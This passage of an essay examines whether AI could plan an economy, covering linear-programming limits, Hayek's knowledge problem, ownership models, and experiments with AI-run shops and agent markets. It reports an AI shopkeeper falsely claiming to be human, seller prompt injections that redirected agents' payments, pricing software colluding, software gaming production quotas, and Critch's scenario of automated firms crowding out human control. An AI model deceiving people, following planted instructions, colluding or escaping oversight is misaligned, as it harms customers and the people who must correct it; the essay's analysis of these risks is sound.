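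No person could manage this choice in an economy with millions of goods. Shalizi imagines weighing a light blue, queen-size cotton sheet against some number of reusable nappies or lab coats in a certain size. A planner, even a dictator, would have to make up most of the weights or generate them by some arbitrary rule, because no one's preferences are that detailed. If people decide only the broad outline, the planning system has to fill in the details, which involve values as much as the outline does. A machine that sets millions of weights therefore has a good deal of authority over the plan, even if people voted for its general aims.

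In McAllester's model, the economy maximises what people consume, weighted by market prices, so purchases act as a kind of vote. He sets aside the fact that richer people have more of these votes, though he suggests that prices would reflect human values better if everyone had the same basic income.

#### Kantorovich's theorem and its limits

McAllester's model has any number of goods and any number of production processes, each running at some rate. The net output of a good is the amount nature supplies, plus the amount the processes make, minus the amount they use. He calls a good internal if it never reaches consumers, like an engine that goes straight into a car. Consumers put prices on all other goods. The theorem is that a plan is optimal, in a sense that needs some care, if and only if each internal good can be given a shadow price so that every process in use breaks even and no idle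 process would make a profit.

This was an odd result for a Soviet economist because it means the best central plan looks the same as a market in which independent producers have competed all profits away. McAllester calls the two "essentially equivalent". Either arrangement could end at the same plan, so the theorem doesn't settle who should have the right to decide.

It doesn't explain how to reach that plan, though. At shadow prices of 1 and 2, a bakery breaks even on every loaf, so even with the right prices the baker has no reason to prefer 40 units to 4 or to none. McAllester says that a working economy would need a method for moving towards the optimum step by step, remeasuring prices along the way, and that the method would have to stay faithful to what people value. A system that maximised total takings could fail to do this. If 20 units of medicine would sell at 5 each but 12 would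 sell at 9, it would make only 12, because 108 is more than 100. McAllester's condition avoids this problem by holding prices fixed when each small change is evaluated.

The theorem has three other limits. It is static, so it describes the best plan at one moment and leaves out new inventions. It is linear, so it assumes that doubling the inputs always exactly doubles the output. It is first-order, so it only covers whether any tiny change would improve the plan.

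The last limit can hide a serious mistake. If the town starts with 40 medicine and no bread, again with values of 4 and 5, nobody is selling bread, so it has no market price and McAllester's convention gives it a price of zero. Baking a loaf would take a machine-hour that earns 2.5 in medicine. No small change helps by the first-order test, so the plan passes even though it is worth 200 and another plan is worth 260. McAllester points out that putting a missing good on sale might improve a plan that passes the test. The bakery that sold exactly 1,000 loaves every Thursday had the same problem, and an occasional trial batch would solve it here too.

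### Twelve million products

With two goods, a planner can compare a few plans by hand. The usual method for larger problems is the simplex method, which George Dantzig invented for the US Air Force in the 1940s. It starts at one extreme plan, such as making nothing, and keeps moving to a neighbouring plan that is worth more until no neighbour is better. In the bread and medicine economy, it might go from nothing to 40 medicine, then to 40 bread and 20 medicine, and stop. According to Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize* (2025), the simplex method is still among the most widely used tools for complicated supply-chain decisions.

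Shalizi estimated how much computing this would take for an entire economy. In 1983 the Soviet Union had about 12 million products, counting each type of ball bearing and each size of brown shoe separately. A good commercial program in 2012 could solve a problem with 12 million variables in a few minutes on a desktop computer, and he generously assumed one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan has to treat the same product in different places as different goods. With only a thousand locations, the plan has 12 billion variables.

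Under the best guarantee available to Shalizi, the number of steps grows roughly as the number of variables to the power 3.5. A problem a thousand times as large then takes about 30 billion times as long, so one second becomes a thousand years. Accepting a slightly worse plan hardly helps, because in the same formula the time depends only weakly on precision. Calculating the prices and letting firms do the rest doesn't help either, because finding the right prices is as hard as finding the plan. Shalizi doubted that anyone would have a workable plan before the early 22nd century.

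Paul Cockshott, who has argued with Allin Cottrell since the early 1990s that computers make socialist planning feasible, was much more optimistic. Dapprich and Greenwood report that in his tests, the time for the simplex method grew roughly with the cube of the number of variables, while the time for his own algorithm grew only slightly faster than the number of variables (as *n* log *n*). He projected that a modern supercomputer could compute a five-year plan for an economy with 200 million products in 22 minutes.

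Most of the gap comes from how fast each estimate assumes computing time grows with the size of the problem. If Shalizi's one second for 12 million variables had grown at Cockshott's rate, 12 billion would have taken about 24 minutes instead of a thousand years. Shalizi's figure is an upper bound for any linear problem, but most of the entries in an economy's table of recipes are zero. A loaf needs perhaps a dozen of the 12 million inputs, and a program that skips the zeros saves a lot of work. Cockshott's figure is also uncertain, because he extrapolated it from tests on small imaginary economies. Still, the thousand-year figure is a poor basis for the case against machine planning.

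*The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) lists a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming among the results that OpenAI released on 24 November 2026. *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Huiberts) explains that earlier guarantees were only weakly polynomial, so the limit on the number of arithmetic steps grew with the number of digits in the data as well as with the size of the problem. With a strongly polynomial algorithm, the limit depends only on the size of the problem, so writing the energy supply as 100.000000001 instead of 100 does not raise it.

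This settles a famous question but changes little for a planner. Planning data rarely contain numbers with many digits, although some scheduling problems that discount far-off costs produce them. A method can also be strongly polynomial and still slow. If its steps grew with the tenth power of the number of goods, planning for a thousand times as many goods would take 10<sup>30</sup> times as long. And the algorithm needs the same data on recipes, supplies and values as any other.

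Another of the OpenAI results, which disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, is mostly not a problem for planners. It means that in some problems the number of steps on the shortest path between two extreme plans grows faster than any polynomial in the problem's size. A simplex method that moves only between such plans therefore cannot be guaranteed to finish in a polynomial number of steps. Huiberts sees limited practical relevance, because working versions of the method use tricks that the theory leaves out. She told Quanta Magazine that nobody has seen the simplex method fail to be fast.

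#### Whole numbers and fixed costs

The solution to a linear programming problem may be for a factory to make 500.7 couches, an example from Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Approach New Speed Limit for Seminal Problem* (2024). Rounding is harmless there, but not when the solution is for a town to open 0.7 of a bakery. Problems that require whole numbers are much harder. Even when every choice is yes or no, the time the best general methods need can double with each extra choice. Choosing which of fifty plants to open gives more than a thousand trillion combinations.

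Fixed costs often create such choices. Suppose that lighting the ovens takes 15 units of energy, however much the bakery bakes. With the original values, the best plan that includes bread is now 30 bread and 25 medicine, worth 245, compared with 200 for medicine alone. But at shadow prices of 1 and 2 the bakery only breaks even on each loaf, so it never earns back the 15. A bakery run for profit would close, and the town would be worse off. Shalizi observes that fixed costs undermine both the planner's calculation and the standard proof that markets are efficient. Real markets cover fixed costs through higher prices and some monopoly power, which a planner could copy or replace with a subsidy.

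A planner needs only a good plan, but it helps to know how close that plan is to the best one. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes the search for the shortest route through 24,978 places in Sweden. Keld Helsgaun found a route in March 2003, and by June researchers had shown that any better route would be less than 0.01 percent shorter. Proving that his route was the shortest took until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on one computer. A plan for supplying bread would be good enough if it were known to be as close to the best as Helsgaun's route was in June. The article recommends that practical systems report the remaining gap along with the plan, which would let the public see how much a better plan could gain.

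### Where the numbers come from

The bread and medicine example began with eight numbers: four for the recipes, two for the supplies and two for the values. Austrian School economists, who follow Mises and Hayek, object that nobody has such numbers until people trade.

Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela argued against computerised planning in 2023. Knowledge Problem quotes them as saying that money prices for machines and materials cannot emerge unless people own and exchange those things. Without those prices there are no profits and losses, so nobody can tell which of the many technically possible projects are worth doing. Suppose a baker finds that a longer, cooler bake uses 1.5 units of energy instead of 2. She looked because energy had become expensive or a rival had undercut her. Without a rival or an energy bill, she would have had no reason to look, and the planner's table would still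 show 2. Boettke and Candela called computer planning "an old wine into an irrelevant new bottle" because a faster computer would still be solving the wrong problem.

Newer writing applies the same point to AI. Zou (2025), in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, accepts that AI makes planning more capable inside firms, platforms and governments, but argues that prediction is different from discovery and that simulated prices lack the competition, profit and loss that give market prices their meaning. In July 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines cited Hayek, in a passage quoted by the blogger DBx, and warned that gathering everyone's knowledge for "a centralized intelligence" runs into the same difficulty as central planning.

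Dapprich and Greenwood think these critics have claimed too much. A planner's table can list many recipes for each good, including bad ones, and the optimisation picks out the ones worth using, which Boettke and Candela say only a market can do.

Shadow prices can also guide a search for recipes that nobody has listed yet. Suppose one bakery's software is given only the prices of energy, at 1 per unit, and machine time, at 2 per hour. It tests a recipe that takes 3 units of energy and 0.4 machine-hours. The inputs cost 3.8 for a loaf worth 4, so the recipe is worth reporting to the planner, and adding it raises the value of the best plan from 260 to about 264. A recipe that takes 1 unit of energy and 1.6 machine-hours costs 4.2, so the bakery can drop it without asking anyone. The bakery uses its local knowledge while accounting for scarcity across the whole economy, as Hayek wanted prices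 to allow.

For consumer goods, Cockshott and Cottrell proposed that the planner adjust each good's shop price until sales match supply, then compare that price with the cost of production. If bread sells out at 5 and costs 4 to make, the planner makes more. If medicine sells out only at 4 and costs 5 to make, the planner makes less. Both sides of the debate let people choose among finished goods, but they disagree about whether the mills, ovens and fuel need separate owners who trade with each other.

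Dapprich and Greenwood concede that Dapprich's plans set totals for whole sectors, not for each plant in each town, and that the two-step adjustment assumes people will soon want roughly what they wanted recently. They think machine learning could improve the forecasts, but that the harder question is who would have a reason to look for better recipes.

Martinelli considers that question fatal to planning. He argues that markets depend on entrepreneurs, who generate new goals, while AI can only find ways to reach goals it is given. The distinction may not matter that much. An entrepreneur who wants to make money already has a goal, and the valuable part is finding an unserved want. The AI model that came up with the newsletter for equipment salespeople was doing that, although one newsletter doesn't show that machines could do it across an economy.

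Gmeiner and Harper's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Calculation* sets a more practical standard, under which an AI can plan an economy if it creates incentives indistinguishable from those that prices create. They compare the AI with real markets, where around 40 percent of new consumer products fail and only about half of the American firms founded in 2012 lasted five years. Markets do better than past planners, they argue, because losses quickly shut down bad ideas. An AI planner would need an equally quick way to detect waste, and bad data would make that harder. If one mill misreports its flour, the planner sends the bakeries the wrong orders, and the bakeries' output then gives it more misleading data. They conclude that an AI-planned economy would still fall short of a market, though more because of politics than calculation, since whoever governs has to choose the goals.

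Total automation should weaken the objection on the production side. A human baker's feel for dough is hard to write down, but a machine's settings can be copied to every bakery overnight. A delivery van's cameras can report a flooded road as soon as the van reaches it. Software can also try thousands of recipes without waiting for a rival firm to appear. However, factory data can't reveal what people want.

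Honesty is a problem on the production side too. Shalizi noted that Soviet managers lied to planners about what their plants could do, and that there was no good mathematical solution. Replacing the managers with software doesn't solve this by itself. If a mill's controller is rewarded for meeting a quota, it does best when the planner underestimates the mill's capacity. Zou counts truthful reporting and the gaming of targets among the problems of comprehensive AI planning. A planner could test the mill by occasionally running it at full capacity, though this would produce some flour that nobody ordered.

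## Would one system give the orders, or many?

A planner that cannot trust a mill's reports about its own capacity could stop asking for them and let the mill's software buy wheat, sell flour and keep the profit. The mill would then lose money by understating its capacity. Many systems would give orders instead of one. By Kantorovich's theorem, both arrangements can produce the same amounts of bread and medicine, but the second moves the right to decide from the planner to the separate systems.

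Economists have long studied a smaller version of this choice. A bakery chain can own all its shops and decide what they bake, or it can license its name to shopkeepers who own their ovens and make that decision themselves.

### Headquarters and the local managers

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) use that choice in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* to work out how advanced AI would affect economic decision-making. Their model builds on Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore's property-rights theory of the firm, which starts from the fact that no contract covers every situation. When the contract leaves something out, whoever owns the oven decides what to do with it. An owner can also take the oven elsewhere if a partnership breaks down, so owners have more reason to put in effort that no contract can specify.

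The simplest version of the model has a headquarters and two bakeries, each with a local manager. The managers and headquarters can all put effort into the business, for example by learning what a neighbourhood likes to eat. Each receives a share of the proceeds equal to what it adds, averaged over every order in which the three could have joined the business (the Shapley value). The managers can cooperate with each other only through headquarters.

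The results depend on two numbers. The coordination gain, λ (lambda), is how many times more valuable a bit of extra effort is when the same people direct both bakeries instead of one. If one shop's spare dough can cover the other's shortage, λ might be 1.5. Local autonomy, α (alpha), is the share of that effort's value that a manager who owns a bakery could still get without headquarters. It is 0 if the shop is useless without the chain's name and suppliers, and 1 if it doesn't need the chain at all.

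Suppose a manager's extra effort is worth 1 when the manager and headquarters run one bakery together. Coordinating both bakeries makes that effort worth λ times as much, and α measures local autonomy. The part of the manager's reward that depends on ownership is λ/6 if headquarters owns both bakeries and 1/6 + α/2 if the manager owns the bakery. The α term is halved because the manager joins before headquarters in half of the possible orders. The manager has more reason to make an effort under central ownership when λ is greater than 1 + 3α, and headquarters always has at least as much reason to make an effort when it owns everything. Central ownership therefore produces more in total if coordination gains are large enough compared with local autonomy, which is the first proposition. If α is 0.2, coordination has to make effort worth more than 1.6 times as much. If α is 0, any gain from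 coordination is enough.

The second proposition covers Hayek's case, in which local knowledge cannot leave the person who has it. Headquarters can own both ovens, but an oven is useless without the knowledge of the manager who runs it. If headquarters is working with only the first manager, owning the second oven adds nothing. Ownership doesn't change headquarters' incentives, but managers have weaker incentives if they own nothing, so total output is higher when the managers own the ovens.

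Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI undermines the assumption behind this second result. AI can read old paper records, pick up habits that skilled workers cannot explain, and find patterns that nobody would have noticed. A shopkeeper used to know better than any distant executive which customer always bought peppermint ice cream, but now Walmart's head office can see this in its sales data. Once headquarters can own the knowledge as well as the oven, the first proposition applies again.

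Headquarters also needs to be able to use all that knowledge. In the third proposition there are *N* bakeries, but headquarters can keep track of only *K* of them. If the managers are all alike, central ownership produces more when

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With ten bakeries and α at 0.2, the second bracket is 1 + 0.2 × 11/9, or about 1.24. The table shows how large the coordination gain must be for central ownership to win.

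| Bakeries headquarters can track, out of 10 | α = 0 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.24 | 1.6 |

If headquarters can follow only two of ten bakeries, it takes ownership away from all ten managers but coordinates just two shops, so coordination must bring a large gain to make central ownership worthwhile. If it can follow all ten, a gain of about 24 percent is enough. AI raises *K*, the number of bakeries headquarters can follow, because a model can read a couple of thousand pages at once and look up the rest as needed.

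The thresholds are sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership can also produce more below them. The paper doesn't estimate λ or α for any actual industry, and for simplicity, its model assumes that coordinating two bakeries multiplies the value of effort by as much as coordinating ten. The model also measures only total output, not who eats the bread or who can change the recipe.

Total automation would also weaken the case for dispersed ownership. In the model, dispersed ownership helps because owners try harder, but a program that never tires may do its best without owning the equipment it uses. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig reply that machines would still run into situations that no contract foresaw, so local programs might need the right to act on their own. But a headquarters could give its programs that right without giving up ownership.

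### What shops have already centralised

Retail chains moved decisions to headquarters long before modern AI. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies built a central computer system that used forecasts of customer traffic to determine when each shop should mix dough, which varieties to promote, when to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, the co-founder, said the company had "removed the decision-making process from the store level". Walmart began linking its stores to its head office by satellite in 1987, and managers at the head office chose what each store would stock and how much.

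Over the same period, large chains grew at the expense of small shops. Single-shop businesses' share of American retail sales and jobs fell from about half in 1977 to about a third in 2007. The four largest retailers' share rose from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite research in which firms that invested more in information technology grew larger, mostly in sales rather than staff.

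This fits their model, but they say the trend so far doesn't necessarily predict what stronger AI will do. Private-equity firms were also buying up small chains during these years. Walmart is also centralised only within the company. It competes with other chains, so a customer who dislikes its bread can shop elsewhere. That choice is a kind of control that people would keep in an economy with five companies like Walmart but lose in an economy with one.

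Some decisions may stay local even in a highly automated economy. Machines have plenty of data about common cases but little about rare ones, and unusual tastes are hard to predict, though Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect that gap to shrink. Some decisions also can't wait for remote instructions. A rover on Mars has to steer itself because signals from Earth take minutes to arrive, and a delivery van sliding on ice has to react immediately. Competition authorities can block mergers, and laws that let people move their data between companies help small firms enter a market. People may also just want a human judge or pilot. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy. Of these obstacles to central control, people could deliberately strengthen only the legal ones.

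### An economy of many agents

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, ask the old question of why one giant firm doesn't already produce everything. Economists have answered that people communicate slowly, shirk when nobody is watching, and create bureaucracy as organisations grow. These limits seem to apply to people but not to AI agents, which can exchange information almost instantly and can be built without a dislike of work. A firm that produces more also collects more data for training its agents, so the largest firm could improve the fastest. In one model Hadfield and Koh discuss, an economy of many specialised firms suddenly becomes one of a few firms that each operate across many industries.

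Control might still be dispersed, because of the law or the need for speed. Each household might then have an agent that shops for it, and each mill and bakery an agent that sells. This would bring the economy closer to the textbook market in one respect, since agents can compare every price with almost no effort. But agents make mistakes about what their users want. Hadfield and Koh point out that these mistakes don't distort prices if no single buyer can move the market much and if the mistakes are independent and cancel out on average.

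Suppose a town has 1,000 households, and each household's AI agent orders one loaf too many or one too few, at random. The total will typically be off by about 32 loaves, which a bakery could easily absorb. If all the agents run on the same model and it overestimates every household's appetite by one loaf, the total will be off by 1,000, because the 1,000 separate buyers share one model's error. The bakery then buys flour that nobody needs, the mill buys wheat to match, and the error affects every price along the chain.

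Hadfield and Koh's example of such shared mistakes is the 2010 "flash crash", which wiped about $1 trillion off American stock markets within 15 minutes. Trading programs probably made it worse.

Many sellers can also end up behaving like one. In simulations, pricing programs that learn by trial and error have settled on prices above the competitive level, although nobody programmed them to collude. There is also evidence of this from German petrol stations that adopted pricing software in 2017. One explanation is that the programs stop experimenting before they learn that a lower price would be more profitable. If the town's ten bakeries all used such software, the town could pay a monopoly price for bread even though there would be no monopolist to break up.

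It would also be hard to hold anyone responsible. People and companies have legal identities that let others sue them, but AI agents have none. Hadfield and Koh consider requiring every agent to have a registered person or company that answers for whatever it does. However, the law rarely holds people liable for things they could neither foresee nor prevent, and users increasingly give their agents very general instructions. The alternative is to treat agents somewhat like corporations, with their own assets that a court could seize. This would compensate a bakery that an agent had cheated, but it would not necessarily give any person a reason to understand what the agent was doing.

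In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, are more hopeful that people could design such an economy well. They distinguish agent economies built on purpose from those that simply emerge, and ask how "permeable" each one is, meaning how easily events inside it affect the ordinary economy and vice versa. They expect that, unless something changes, a very permeable economy that nobody designed will emerge. Agents would then buy and sell in the same markets as everyone else, and a crash among them could spread to people's savings.

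They suggest keeping some separation, perhaps by giving agents their own currency, which people could exchange for ordinary money only under certain controls. In one of their examples, two people's assistants want the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One gives way and receives some of the currency, which it can spend later on something its user cares about more. If every user started with the same amount, a rich person's agent couldn't simply outbid a poor person's. They concede that a more capable agent might still get more out of the same budget, and that people without an agent would need some other way to take part.

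Governments could also offer rewards in such a market for meeting a public goal, such as cutting pollution, and let the agents find ways to do it. The paper calls this a mission economy. People would control the rewards and leave individual trades to the agents, which is probably as much control as anyone could have over millions of transactions a day. But keeping an agent economy separate from the human one requires many countries and companies to cooperate, since none of them alone controls how connected the two are.

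### Shops that AI already runs

Existing experiments are tiny compared with any of these scenarios, but they show what happens when an agent makes a business's daily decisions. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes two phases of a shop that the company ran in its San Francisco office with Andon Labs, which tests AI agents. In the first phase, which lasted about a month, an agent called Claudius, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers. It lost money, let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost, and at one point claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius".

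For the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius newer models, better records of what it had paid for its stock, and a boss, another agent called Seymour Cash. Cash set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. The shop also expanded to New York and London. Weeks with losses became rare, but Cash may have had little to do with it. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half, but Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic attributes more of the improvement to a simple procedure that made Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting them.

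Claudius and Cash ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots, which Anthropic gives as one reason for Cash's poor results as boss. The shared blind spots are a small example of the correlated error that Hadfield and Koh worry about. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such deals. A third agent, which designed branded T-shirts and other merchandise, was more useful, apparently because it had a separate job.

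The staff could still take back control of the shop. During a vote on a name for the boss agent, an employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had backed a name suggested by a colleague called Mihir. Claudius then confused naming the boss with choosing one, and announced that Mihir was the new chief executive. The people overseeing the project reversed this. That was easy when the business was a few fridges in their own offices. Humans also delivered the goods and stacked the shelves.

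Andon Labs then moved to a real shop, signing a three-year lease in San Francisco and asking an agent, Luna, to open a store there for under $100,000 and make a profit, according to SFist (2026). Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken. It chose the products, set the prices and hired staff, but failed to schedule any of them for opening day. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes human attendants greeting customers and restocking shelves while the agent handles inventory, pricing and suppliers.

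By late April the shop had lost around $13,000, according to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*, and needed about $500 a day to cover its monthly costs, including $7,500 in rent. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna forecast a profit within three months and that the founders thought this unlikely. The founders hadn't expected the shop to make much money, so its losses are weak evidence about what an agent could do with a business chosen for its profitability.

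Andon Labs has also opened a café that its cofounder Lukas Petersson says has no human "decision-makers". Fortune (2026) reports that a lead agent acts as chief executive, and other agents under it handle purchasing, logistics and talking to customers. When the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed people by phone and made the offers.

In these businesses machines direct and people do the physical work, which is nearly the opposite of an automated bakery with a human manager. *On Running a Real Business*, a post on Andon Market's website, describes the shop's agent, Luna, as making dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and turning to "the Board" when it gets stuck. The people at the top chose the objective, paid for the lease and can end the experiment. They keep authority and can reverse course, though they leave nearly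 all the decisions to Luna.

### Agents trading with agents

A shop with an AI manager still sells to people, but in *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft and Arizona State University simulated a market in which AI agents did both the buying and the selling. Up to 100 invented customers and 300 invented businesses each had their own agent. If a customer wanted a particular dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating, for example, the customer's agent searched for restaurants, exchanged messages with their agents, compared offers and paid.

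The researchers scored each purchase as the meal's value to the customer minus its price. A suitable meal was worth twice the average price of its dishes, and an unsuitable one was worth nothing. For example, a customer who wanted outdoor seating and paid $10 for a dish with an average price of $11 gained $12 if the restaurant had outdoor seating and lost $10 if it didn't.

When the researchers handed the agents the three best matches for each request, the best models came very close to the highest total gain the market allowed. When the agents had to search for themselves, the leading models still beat a buyer who picked the cheapest restaurant with the right dish and ignored the seating. But increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 cut customers' gains by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on a minimal reasoning setting, and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most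 models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see.

The agents also favored the first proposal they received, accepting it 60 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and almost never accepting the third. In most cases, this gave the first proposal a 10- to 30-fold advantage. If a bread market worked this way, a bakery would gain more from replying a tenth of a second sooner than from baking better bread, and production would depend on reply times rather than customers' tastes.

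Some sellers in the experiment cheated by claiming fake awards, inventing customer reviews, or hiding text in their descriptions that looked like an instruction to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of this, but the hidden instructions often led GPT-4o and two smaller open models to send every payment to the cheating seller.

The experiment dates from October 2025, and newer models have come out since. Unlike real shoppers, the agents also could not learn from one purchase to the next. A rule that made agents wait for several offers might remove much of the first-offer problem. The more lasting finding is that small features of a market's design can determine whether thousands of separate choices add up to what the customers wanted.

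Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) was a smaller test with real goods. It gave 69 employees each a $100 budget and a Claude agent, which interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then bargained for a week without human approval of any deal. They closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then met to exchange the items. One employee's agent bought him exactly the same snowboard he already owned, apparently because it had identified his taste without recognizing that he needed only one.

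Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, it secretly gave about half of the people Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model. For the same item, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more on average, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. The median price in the market was $12. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was.

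The people with the weaker agent didn't notice the disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant perfectly fair, they rated their deals at 4.06, and people with Opus rated theirs at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. People who asked for aggressive bargaining did no better once Anthropic accounted for their higher asking prices. The participants were volunteers from one AI company and the sums were small. But if the same thing happened with rent and wages, people with weaker agents could steadily lose money to people with stronger ones, even if everyone had an agent.

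### The production web

In each of these experiments, agents acted for somebody. In 2021 the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch published a story about an economy in which this gradually stops being true. Companies buy software that helps managers make decisions, and find that it makes better decisions without the managers. The most automated companies move fastest, so they grow, and the others copy them or fail. The automated companies increasingly trade materials, construction and energy with each other, forming what Critch calls a "production web" that can keep going without outside input. Each company serves its own objective well, and for a long time people enjoy cheap goods. By the time people understand that the web as a whole isn't working for them, they depend on it too much to shut it down. Eventually it uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinkable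 water.

In the story, nobody seizes power and there is no central planner. Having many competing systems doesn't protect anyone, because competition pushes people out of the decisions. If a board slows its company down to check what it is doing, the company loses business to competitors whose boards don't.

Companies would not need human customers if they reinvested all their profits in machines to make more machines, because their own growth would be the final demand. In McAllester's version of Kantorovich's theorem, an oven has value only because of the bread it helps to make, so a web of companies that sold nothing to people would have nothing to set its prices by. But that result assumes that the goal of production is what people consume.

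Suppose the web and the part of the economy that serves people start out the same size, and the web grows 10 percent a year while the other part grows 2 percent. After 50 years, the part that serves people would be about 2 percent of the total but 2.7 times its original size, so people could be getting richer the whole time. The danger would be that both parts bid for the same land, water and electricity, and the web could pay more every year.

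Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or more machines. Some "mutant" machines tend to make more than one copy of themselves, and nobody can reliably tell them apart from the rest. In every stable outcome the mutants take over, all economic activity consists of machines making machines, and human consumption falls to zero. The result depends on the mutants being hard to spot, which is a reason to inspect machines. Having many owners doesn't prevent it if none of them can tell which machines are mutants.

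Critch's story also assumes that the companies' owners cannot or will not act together. They could tell their companies to pay out profits, and governments could tax the web or cut off its electricity while it still depended on a grid that people ran. Whether they would act in time depends on how hard companies and countries are competing, and on whether the owners include most people or only a few. The story shows one way that dispersal could fail, but not that this is likely.

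Which of the two extremes is easier to correct depends on what has gone wrong. If one of ten independent bakeries makes bad bread, the town can buy from the other nine, which is much easier than dismissing a planner that supplies all its bread. If the trouble lies in how all the bakeries, mills and power companies interact, people at least know whom to confront when there is a single planner. In a web, they could replace any one company, but its competitors would carry on in the same way.

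The number of systems is also a poor guide to how many people share control. One company could own a thousand competing agents, all running on the same model, and an elected parliament could oversee a single planner. Having many systems helps people when purchases start from what those people want and when they can switch suppliers. Switching requires them to tell a good agent from a bad one, which the participants in Project Deal couldn't do.

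Losses also provide a crude safeguard. If Andon Labs' founders stopped paying attention, Luna could keep ordering candles only until the money ran out, whereas a profitable shop could keep running indefinitely.

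## Can a system that models people's needs know what they want?

An agent that shops for somebody, or a planner that bakes for them, needs some idea of what that person is after, and people are often after several things at once. Walter, a retired man with high blood pressure, needs bread with very little salt, but he wants the salty rye he grew up eating. He buys sliced white because the rye has usually sold out by the time he reaches the shop. If he talked it over with his doctor, he would settle on rye on Sundays and low-salt bread the rest of the week.

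A need is something a person must have to stay well, whether or not they know it. A want is what they would like to have. A choice is what they take from the available options at the prices they face. A considered judgement is what they would decide after thinking it through with the relevant facts. A system with Walter's medical records would send him low-salt bread, one with his receipts would send sliced white, and one that asked what he wanted would send rye. His considered judgement, the Sunday arrangement, is harder to find, and if he hasn't thought of it yet, there is nothing for a model to predict.

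### Building a preference model

A preference model can learn from what people do, what they answer in surveys, and what they say in conversation.

Purchases are easy to collect and hard to fake, since each one costs the buyer money. A program compares what a person bought with what else was on the shelf and infers the values that would explain the pattern. Walter's receipts suggest he likes sliced white bread, but if he buys none for a week, he may have lost his taste for it or filled his freezer, and a program could confuse the two. An agent in Project Deal made this kind of mistake when it bought an employee the same snowboard he already owned.

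A survey can include a direct question about rye, and because everyone gets the same questions, their answers are easy to compare. It misses whatever nobody thought to ask. Answering also doesn't commit people to buying anything, so they can say they want wholemeal and go on buying white.

In an interview, Walter might bring up his blood pressure himself, and the interviewer could ask more about it. But people describe themselves as they see themselves. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou et al., 2024) suggests that interviews may bring out people's values without showing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake.

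Many recent attempts use a language model for all of this. The builder puts a person's records, survey answers or interview transcript into the prompt and tells the model to answer new questions as that person would. Researchers call the result a digital twin. Park and colleagues identified at least two ways it works. Sometimes the answer is already in the transcript, in a passage about something else. Other times the model infers it, for example, concluding that a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no boss.

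### How well the twins know individuals

Park and colleagues first published their results in 2024 and have since updated them with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also filled in surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. The researchers made several twins of each person from different material and tested them on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a widely used survey of American attitudes. They kept each person's answers to those questions out of the prompt. Participants answered the questions again two weeks later, because people don't always give the same answers twice.

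| Basis for the prediction | Share of answers right |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Twin with demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| Twin with survey answers | 69.3% |
| Twin with interview | 69.4% |
| Twin with both | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Researchers often divide a twin's accuracy by the person's own two-week consistency, a method that *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes. The best twin here scores about 92 percent that way, but giving everybody the most common answer would score 75 percent. The twin therefore covers about two-thirds of the distance from that baseline to the person's own consistency.

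The extra interview and survey material didn't help when real money was at stake. In the games, participants made decisions such as how much of a sum to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twin with both interview and survey missed their choices by 0.29 on average. The twin with only demographic facts missed by 0.27, and predicting the average choice for everyone missed by 0.28. Participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. Even with two hours of interview to draw on, the twins acted too much like the people in economics textbooks who maximize their earnings. The games are the part of the study closest to the spending decisions a planner would have to predict.

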